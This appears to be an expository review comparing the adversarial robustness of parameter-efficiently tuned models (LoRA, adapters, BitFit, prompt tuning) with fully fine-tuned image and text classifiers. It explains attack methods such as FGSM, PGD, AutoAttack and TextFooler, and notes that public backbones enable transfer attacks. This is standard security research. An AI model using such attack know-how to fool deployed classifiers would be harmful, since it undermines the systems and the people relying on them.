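# Adversarial robustness of parameter-efficiently tuned models compared with fully fine-tuned ones

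## Tuning methods, attacks and measures of robustness

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Changing a photograph in a way no person would notice, or replacing one word of a film review with a synonym, is often enough to make a model misclassify an input it had classified correctly.

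Few developers now train a classifier from scratch. Most take a backbone, a network that someone else has already trained on a large general collection of images or text, and adapt it to a narrower task such as telling bird species apart. Full fine-tuning, the older method, updates every weight. Parameter-efficient tuning trains a small share of the weights, or small added parts, and leaves the rest frozen. Its inventors designed it to save memory and storage, without security in mind. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared model with a hundred small additions takes up about 354 gigabytes. Whether parameter-efficient tuning makes a model easier or harder to fool than full fine-tuning can depend on the exact method, the attack and the measure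 of robustness.

### What each method trains

One formula covers the whole family. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, splits a model's parameters into a pretrained set $\Theta$ and a trained set $\Phi$. Training on a dataset $D$ with loss $L$ then means finding

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\}).$$

The set $\Phi$ may consist of new parameters or be a subset of $\Theta$. In full fine-tuning, $\Phi$ is all of $\Theta$.

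To see where the methods differ one has to look inside a transformer, the type of network that nearly all of this research uses. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and it represents each piece of the input (a fragment of a word, a patch of an image) as a vector. In the widely used text model BERT-base and its image counterpart ViT-Base the vector has 768 entries and there are 12 blocks. Each block has two parts. In the attention part, matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn every vector into a query, a key and a value, and the block computes

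$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each position thus receives a weighted mixture of the values at all positions, which a fourth matrix, $W_o$, projects back. The feed-forward part then processes each position on its own, through two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Around both parts run skip connections, which add a part's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the result.

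Linear probing trains only the final classification layer, which takes the last block's output as its input. With ten classes and a 768-entry output vector, this layer has 7,690 parameters. Most of the other methods train this layer too, so a comparison between LoRA and linear probing, for example, is between training the layer together with LoRA's added weights and training the layer alone.

**Adapters** are small extra layers. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two into every block, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each squeezes the vector $h$ down to a narrow width $m$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, widens it again and adds the result back:

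$$h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}.$$

An adapter of width $m$ on vectors of length $d$ has $2md + d + m$ parameters, or 99,136 for a width of 64 and a vector length of 768. The projections start near zero, so the network initially behaves almost exactly like the backbone. Houlsby and colleagues also retrained the layer normalisation, so part of the backbone changed too. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, their adapters reached an average score of 80.0, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained parameters.

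**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no layer. It takes an existing weight matrix $W_0$, freezes it, and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0x + BAx, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is small, and a constant $\alpha/r$ scales the correction. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so this model too begins as an exact copy of the backbone. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, compared with $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$ for full fine-tuning. On a 768 by 768 matrix, rank 8 trains 8 × 1,536 = 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 trained in full fine-tuning.

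After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard the two thin matrices, which leaves a transformer with the same architecture as a fully fine-tuned one. Any difference in robustness between the two must then come from the weight values that training produced.

Papers differ in which matrices they apply LoRA to. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, apply it only to the query and value matrices of an image model. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, apply it to all four attention matrices. Adapter placement also varies, with Hua and colleagues placing one adapter in each block instead of two.

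**Bias-only tuning** is called BitFit. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ shifts the output by the same amount whatever the input. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the biases in the attention, feed-forward and normalisation parts of every block, together with the classification layer. The biases make up 0.09% of BERT-base's parameters. Average scores on GLUE's development data were 82.4 for BitFit, 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 for a frozen backbone. Training an equally large random selection of weights scored 78.5, so the choice of parameters matters as well as their number.

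**Prompt tuning** keeps the network's weights fixed and adds trainable vectors to its input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) placed a few of these vectors before the embedded input text, where they act like words outside the model's vocabulary. Five vectors contain 20,480 parameters, compared with 11 billion in the model. The related method in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) supplies trainable vectors at every layer, where attention uses them as additional keys and values. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested both options for images. Fifty prompts at the first layer add 0.04% to ViT-Base's parameter count, and fifty separate prompts at every layer add 0.53%.

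In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) append a fixed sentence with a blank to the input and then update all the weights. Despite the word "prompts" in its name, this method is full fine-tuning with a different output format.

These designs are closer to each other than they look. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rewrote prefix-tuning algebraically and obtained

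$$h \leftarrow (1-\lambda(x))\,h + \lambda(x)\,\mathrm{softmax}(xW_qP_k^\top)P_v,$$

where $P_k$ and $P_v$ are the trained prefix vectors and $\lambda(x)$ is the share of attention that falls on them. That is nearly the adapter formula, with a weighted sum in place of a plain one. Adapters, LoRA and prefixes all compute a small change to a hidden vector and combine it with what the frozen network produced anyway. So whatever weaknesses the frozen computation has remain in the tuned model, unless the small change happens to counteract them.

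### How attackers build adversarial examples

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ as another valid image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the model puts in a different class. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

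To find such an image, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

This is the inner maximisation. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so every practical attack approximates it and may miss an adversarial example.

The cheapest approximation takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

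$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Their explanation of why this works starts with linear models. If a weight vector has $n$ entries of average size $m$, adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. No input value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift grows with the number of values, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. They argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same method to work. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it fooled one of their networks 89.4% of the time.

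FGSM was a method for speed. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, its purpose was never to find the best perturbation, and many smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes those smaller steps, and after each one it pushes the image back inside the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

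Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection that keeps the change within $S$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

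PGD, as people commonly run it, can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a model is extremely confident. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on how confident the model is. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries to the model instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, and for 13 of them it cut robust accuracy by more than 10%.

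Perturbation budgets differ as much as attacks do. Hua and colleagues test with ten PGD steps at 8/255, while Li and colleagues use fifteen steps at 1/255. Because the first budget is eight times the second, the raw percentages in the two papers can't be compared, even where the tuning methods and datasets are the same.

Attacks on text replace words or characters, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount such as 1/255, as a pixel value can. TextFooler ranks the words of a sentence by their importance to the model's prediction and replaces the important ones with synonyms, chosen from words with similar embeddings (the vectors that represent words). Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the replacements by how much each word matters and how far its replacement lowers the probability of the correct class. *Adversarial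 GLUE* (Wang, Xu et al., 2021) describes two more attacks: BERT-ATTACK, which uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context, and TextBugger, which inserts typing errors such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Other attacks use only misspellings. Human readers do not always agree that the altered sentence keeps its original meaning.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of text attack. Raman and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. It classified 93.6% of clean sentences correctly, but its accuracy fell to 70.3% under BERT-ATTACK, 45.2% under misspellings and 40.2% under TextFooler. Attacks with the same name can also differ. The version of TextBugger used in this study, under which accuracy was 65.4%, only substitutes words.

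### Adversarial training with frozen weights

The most dependable defence known for image models is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and FGSM images half and half, and their network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss over perturbations and the developer minimises that worst-case loss over weights. Hua and colleagues adapted it to tuned models:

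$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\, \theta \cup \hat\theta)\right].$$

The frozen weights are $\theta$ and the tunable ones are $\hat\theta$. In full fine-tuning, $\theta$ is empty. In prompt tuning, $\hat\theta$ contains the prompts and the classification layer, and $\theta$ contains all the other weights.

In this formula, the attack optimises $\delta$ against the entire network, including the frozen part, while training can adjust only $\hat\theta$. In linear probing, the frozen backbone determines how far each perturbation shifts the features, and training can change only how the last layer uses them. Freezing the backbone also saves less computing time than one might expect. Hua and colleagues generate each training example with seven PGD steps, and each step backpropagates through the whole backbone to the pixels,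 however few weights the method updates.

Words are discrete, so adversarial training on text can't search smoothly for the most harmful change to an input. Raman and colleagues instead perturb the word embeddings by a single gradient step and train on the result. They then test with actual word swaps, so the changes a text model sees in training may differ from those it is tested on.

### What the attacker knows

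PGD assumes an attacker who has the tuned model's weights and can compute gradients through all of them. Image studies usually make this assumption, and it is the right one for measuring worst-case robustness.

A weaker attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Square Attack, TextFooler and PWWS work this way, using the model's output scores but not its weights. In practice, the number of queries the model's operator allows limits these attacks.

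Parameter-efficient tuning also makes attacks built on the public backbone important. Many backbones are free to download, so an attacker who knows which one a tuned model came from can build adversarial examples against it and count on them to transfer, without ever having seen or queried the tuned model. Mądry and colleagues studied a similar attacker, who knows roughly the architecture and the training data. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest fully informed attack and more than 64% against transferred examples. An attacker with the public backbone knows more than theirs did. If the victim tuned ViT-Base with fifty prompts at every layer, only the classification layer and the prompts, which make up 0.53% of the parameter count, stay secret. Full fine-tuning at least allows every weight to move away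 from its published value.

### Measures that disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of the originally correct answers that the attack turns into errors:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

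Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has 94% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and model B has 85% and 38%. A has the higher robust accuracy. But out of 100 examples, the attack succeeds on 54 of the 94 that A answers correctly (57.4%) and 47 of the 85 that B does (55.3%), so B is more robust by attack success rate.

Something like this happens in real data. Hua and colleagues adversarially tuned Swin, an image transformer, and averaged the results over two datasets. The success rates below are calculated from those averages.

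| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 94% | 40% | 57.4% |
| Model B (invented) | 85% | 38% | 55.3% |
| Swin, full fine-tuning | 85.19% | 54.13% | 36.5% |
| Swin, LoRA | 83.52% | 53.57% | 35.9% |

Full fine-tuning has higher robust accuracy, while LoRA has a lower attack success rate. Both gaps are around half a point, so it is sensible to treat the methods as tied, but a paper that reported only one of these measures could present one method as more robust.

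Robust accuracy is more useful than attack success rate to someone running a system under attack, because it measures how often the system is still right. Attack success rate can make a poor model look robust. A classifier with 10% clean and 9% robust accuracy, for example, would have an attack success rate of only 10%. This matters when comparing tuning methods, which often differ in clean accuracy. On five fine-grained image tasks, Jia and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 88.54% for full fine-tuning and 79.32% for linear probing. Li and colleagues avoid choosing between the two measures by recording clean and robust accuracy throughout training and comparing the area under the curve of best trade-offs. This uses more of the information, but it describes a whole training run rather than the single model that would be deployed.

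Even a fair robustness score does not show where the robustness came from. A tuned model may inherit some of it from a backbone that was adversarially trained before adaptation, and may gain more from adversarial training on the new task. Hua and colleagues separated these two sources by tuning the same robust backbone twice, once on clean images and once on adversarial ones. Because tuning on clean images does not train a model to resist attacks, they attributed the robustness of the clean-tuned model mainly to the backbone.

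The two questions are therefore which tuned model is more robust, given the same backbone, attack, budget and measure, and whether its robustness came from the backbone or the tuning.

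## What theory says about freezing the backbone

Inherited robustness has a proven guarantee for linear probing, which leaves the backbone unchanged. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved that if an attack can barely change the features a frozen backbone computes, it can do only limited damage to a linear classifier that uses them. This guarantee does not cover LoRA, adapters or prompts, because they change the features. A separate argument, that training more weights makes a model more fragile, relies on a toy model with a mistake in its algebra.

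### A guarantee for linear probing

Write the tuned model as $f(x) = Wg(x)$. The backbone $g$ turns an image into a vector of features, and each row of the matrix $W$ turns that vector into a score for one class. If an attacker changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, the score from a row $w$ changes by $w \cdot (g(x+\delta) - g(x))$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

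$$|\text{change in score}| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2.$$

Linear probing can change only the first factor, $\|w\|_2$.

Nern and colleagues turn this into a test for single images. Suppose the model puts $x$ in class $y$. An attack succeeds only if it wipes out the lead of $y$ over some other class $j$, and the weights behind that lead are $W_y - W_j$. The prediction therefore survives every perturbation within the budget if

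$$\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon}\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

This margin condition assumes only that the last layer is linear. It holds however the backbone and the layer came by their weights.

Suppose $y$ leads its only rival, $j$, by 3.0 and $W_y - W_j = (0.9, 1.2)$, a vector of length 1.5. The features must move by at least 3.0/1.5 = 2.0 before the prediction can change. If no permitted perturbation moves them more than 1.6, the lead shrinks by at most 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, and $y$ still leads by at least 0.6. If a perturbation moves them by 2.5, the outcome depends on the direction. A shift of (−1.5, −2.0) cuts the lead by 3.75 and flips the prediction, while a shift of (2.0, −1.5), of the same length, leaves the lead unchanged.

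Their other theorem bounds the average loss. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $C_2$, that it changes by at most $C_1$ times the change in the scores, and that the $n$ test inputs are independent draws, with the model fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$L_{\text{adv}} - L \;\le\; C_1\, L_\alpha(W)\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

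Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L$ are the expected losses with and without an attack, and $L_\alpha(W)$ measures the size of the last layer's weights. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $L_\alpha(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. Nern and colleagues call the average in the middle the adversarial sensitivity score. The last term accounts for the error from estimating with a finite sample and vanishes as $n$ grows.

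Both bounds were loose. Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained convolutional networks, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and trained a linear layer on each for three new tasks. They attacked with 20 PGD steps, at a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one. In the table, the scaled loss gap is the measured rise in loss divided by $C_1 L_\alpha(W)$. The sensitivity score should never fall below this gap.

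| Backbone | New task | Scaled loss gap | Sensitivity score | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |
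| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The score was between about 12 and 55 times the scaled gap. Every image that met the margin condition withstood the attack, but so did many that did not meet it. Meeting the condition here does not quite prove robustness, because Nern and colleagues used PGD to estimate how far the features could move, and PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

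Stable features make a linear classifier robust, but the classifier can also be robust when its features are unstable, because the last layer may ignore the directions in which they move. An attacker can usually change a standard backbone's features a lot, so the theorems are of very little use in predicting whether a classifier built on one is robust.

A robust backbone also does not stay robust on every kind of image. With the same weights, the ImageNet network had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing that Nern and colleagues enlarged to fit the network. Freezing preserves the function that the backbone computes, but a function that is stable on familiar images can be unstable on others.

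The loss bound also suggests keeping the last layer's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the longest row of weights for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 backbone shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller rise doesn't by itself show that the model is more robust, because halving every weight in the layer would also change the loss but leave each image in the same class, with or without an attack. The margin condition avoids this problem because the lead and the weights shrink together.

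### Why a low-rank update can still be a large one

The guarantee carries over only if the function $g$ stays unchanged. LoRA and adapters change $g$ even though they leave the pretrained weights in place, and prompts and retrained biases change it too. The theorems can still be applied to the tuned model, but only with a sensitivity score measured after tuning. When Nern and colleagues fully fine-tuned the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.98 to 8.93.

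A guarantee from before tuning could survive if tuning changed the features only slightly. Call the tuned backbone $g'$, and suppose that it differs from $g$ by at most $\tau$ on $x$ and on every permitted $x+\delta$. Then, by the triangle inequality,

$$\|g'(x+\delta) - g'(x)\|_2 \le \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 + 2\tau.$$

In the example above, the features could move by 1.6 and the limit was 2.0, so $\tau$ could be at most 0.2, assuming the same lead and last layer. An inheritance theorem for LoRA therefore needs a bound on how far tuning moves the features, and training few weights doesn't provide one.

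The rank of a LoRA update limits how many independent directions it acts in, but not how strongly it acts in them. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1, the update $c\,uv^\top$ has rank 1 for every nonzero $c$ and scales the length of any input along $v$ by $|c|$. With $c = 100$, the update turns a perturbation of length 0.01 along $v$ into a change of length 1 in the layer's output. An update of 0.001 times the identity matrix has full rank, yet it changes the output by only a thousandth of the input's length. Similarly, an adapter's narrow middle layer limits the number of directions, but its two projection matrices can grow to any size.

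*Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) redesigns LoRA to limit the size of the update as well as its rank. It constructs $A$ and $B$ from other trainable matrices so that all singular values of the update (the factors by which it stretches different directions) stay below a chosen limit. The goal was to reduce forgetting and make training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, not to resist attacks. Even with such a limit, a guarantee would weaken quickly with depth. If tuning allowed each of 12 successive layers to amplify a perturbation by 10% more, the bound for all 12 would grow by a factor of $1.1^{12}$, or about 3.1.

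Large low-rank updates also occur in practice. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions" to language models, while full fine-tuning almost never does. These are strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the pretrained ones. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, while LoRA concentrated comparable energy in at most $r$ directions, where $r$ is its rank.

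Suppose that two updates have the same sum of squared singular values, and that each spreads it evenly over its directions. In an update with 385 directions, each singular value is $1/\sqrt{385}$, or 5%, of the update's overall norm. In a LoRA update with 16 directions, it is 25%. An attacker looks for the worst direction, where the LoRA update is about five times as strong. Training settings also matter a great deal. Xie and Alanwar found intruder dimensions in 91% of the layers of a rank-256 LoRA model based on Mistral-7B, and in 27% after they halved the learning rate.

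These two studies measured forgetting and did not test models on adversarial examples. Their results cast doubt on the assumption that training few weights keeps a model close to its backbone, but they don't show that LoRA makes models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### A toy model of how many weights to train

Li and colleagues ask whether training more weights lets a classifier rely on weaker features. They build on a toy problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time, and small perturbations cannot reverse it. Each of $d$ other features comes from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each is nearly useless alone.

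Together they are useful, because their average has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. A classifier that takes the sign of the average is right at least 99% of the time when $\eta \ge 2.33/\sqrt{d}$, since 99% of values in a standard normal distribution lie below 2.33. With 10,000 features, $\eta = 0.0233$ is enough. But an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can turn a mean of $\eta$ into $-\eta$, which reduces accuracy from 99% to 1%.

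Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy against that attack. This trade-off comes from the data, so it applies regardless of which weights someone trains. But changing the training objective helps. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier trained on the adversarial loss gets 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy by relying on $x_1$.

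Li and colleagues start with the averaging classifier, which gives every weak feature a weight of $1/d$, and represent fine-tuning as adding another $1/d$ to $k$ of those weights. They calculate that the score has mean $\frac{d+k}{d}\eta$ and variance $\frac{d+k}{d^2}$ (taking $y = +1$), which gives 99% accuracy when

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}}.$$

For full fine-tuning they set $k = d$, which lowers the requirement to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$. They conclude that a fully fine-tuned model can reach high accuracy with weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

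The mean is right, but the variance is wrong. A feature with weight $2/d$ contributes $4/d^2$ to the variance. The published formula gives it $2/d^2$, as if the old and new weights acted on two separate features with independent noise. The correct variance is

$$k\cdot\frac{4}{d^2} + (d-k)\cdot\frac{1}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

With 10,000 weak features, the two formulas give these minimum values of $\eta$:

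| Weights updated ($k$) | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 100 | 0.0232 | 0.0234 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

In the last row, doubling every weight of the linear classifier doubles its score without changing its sign, so every decision and the requirement stay the same. Between no tuning and full fine-tuning, the corrected requirement rises slightly, by at most 6%, at $k = d/3$. Partial tuning therefore needs marginally *stronger* features than either extreme, but only because it weights equally good features unequally. Training for clean accuracy gives no reason to weight them this way. If anything, it would add weight to $x_1$, which has zero weight in the starting classifier.

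A second problem would remain even if the variance were right. The strength of the weak features, $\eta$, is a property of the data, so tuning cannot lower it. If the data stay fixed and only $k$ changes, shifting every weak feature by $\epsilon$ against the label lowers the score by $\frac{d+k}{d}\epsilon$, while the average score is $\frac{d+k}{d}\eta$. The attack therefore reduces the average score to zero at $\epsilon = \eta$ for every value of $k$.

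The published formula does fit a different assumption, that tuning adds $k$ new weak features that the backbone had ignored, since their noise would be independent. This is a reasonable picture of a model picking up fragile cues from its new task, but $k$ would then be the number of new features, which is hard to estimate from the number of trained weights. A rank-1 LoRA update can respond to every input of a layer, because $A$ has an entry for each one, and linear probing can use any feature that the backbone computes.

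So the toy problem still illustrates how a classifier's accuracy can depend on fragile features, but it gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to rely on them more than parameter-efficient tuning does. Li and colleagues call the calculation preliminary and use it to motivate their experiments, which do not depend on it. The experiments don't support a simple rule based on the number of weights trained either, because linear probing, which trains the fewest, gave some of the worst trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

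## Image classifiers tuned without adversarial training

In most of Li and colleagues' comparisons, parameter-efficient tuning gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than full fine-tuning, but there were clear exceptions. The differences appeared at a perturbation budget of 1/255, far below the usual 8/255.

All 231 models started from one backbone, a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,843 classes). The tuning methods were full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit, LoRA, adapters, Compacter and (IA)³. Compacter is an adapter that builds its two projection matrices out of much smaller ones, which cuts the number of trained weights. (IA)³ trains vectors that rescale the attention keys and values and the feed-forward activations. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects in 256 classes), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford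 Dogs (120 breeds). A sixth dataset, DomainNet, was used to test the models on unfamiliar image styles without an attacker.

### Robustness rises and then falls

Most studies attack only the finished model. Li and colleagues attacked each model during training, every 50 weight updates for the first 700 updates and less often after that, using 15 PGD steps each time.

On Caltech-256, models tuned with BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Their robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, when the attack succeeded on roughly nine in ten of the images the models classified correctly. Robust accuracy fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning and BitFit.

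Robust accuracy rises at first because the new classification layer starts with random weights. The model is initially right on about one image in 256, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to fragile features of the new task, which the model starts to rely on once it has made full use of the backbone's features. That is plausible, but they did not measure which features the models used.

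The fall in robustness may also have little to do with adapting a pretrained model. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a similar fall in networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Training them past the point of lowest test loss sometimes improved accuracy but made them significantly more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Robust accuracy dropped sharply on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs while clean accuracy gained its last 10 points. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all occur in the pretraining data, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last 2 points.

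Accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image levelled off on DomainNet instead of collapsing, and full fine-tuning did best, with 73% against 61% for linear probing. An earlier paper, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), found that "effective robustness", meaning accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict, grows, peaks and fades during tuning. This looks closer to the adversarial pattern, but effective robustness can fade while accuracy on shifted images holds steady.

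### The area under the frontier

If robustness changes this much during training, a comparison of methods depends on when one looks. Li and colleagues therefore score the whole training run. They plot every checkpoint by its robust accuracy $R_t$ and clean accuracy $C_t$, and discard each checkpoint that another one beats on both. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier. Their score is the area under it, which, if one joins the points in steps, is the area of the region

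$$\{(r,a) : 0 \le r \le R_t \text{ and } 0 \le a \le C_t \text{ for some checkpoint } t\}.$$

Suppose model X has two checkpoints on its frontier, an early one with 25% robust and 70% clean accuracy and a final one with 10% and 90%. Its area is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.195. Model Y has 35% and 60% at its early checkpoint and 5% and 90% at its final one, for an area of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.225. Y has the larger area, but at the end of training it is half as robust as X. The area includes robustness reached early in training, which a developer can keep only by stopping early and accepting lower clean accuracy.

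The table gives the areas and the share of weights each method trains. The averages in the last row are calculated from the other rows.

| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
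| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.116 | 0.057 | 0.274 | 0.111 | 0.057 |

Clean accuracy is at most 1, so an area can't be larger than a run's highest robust accuracy. BitFit's area of 0.33 on Caltech-256 therefore means its robust accuracy peaked at about 33% or more, so the "about 25%" above is a rough figure that doesn't reflect real differences between the methods.

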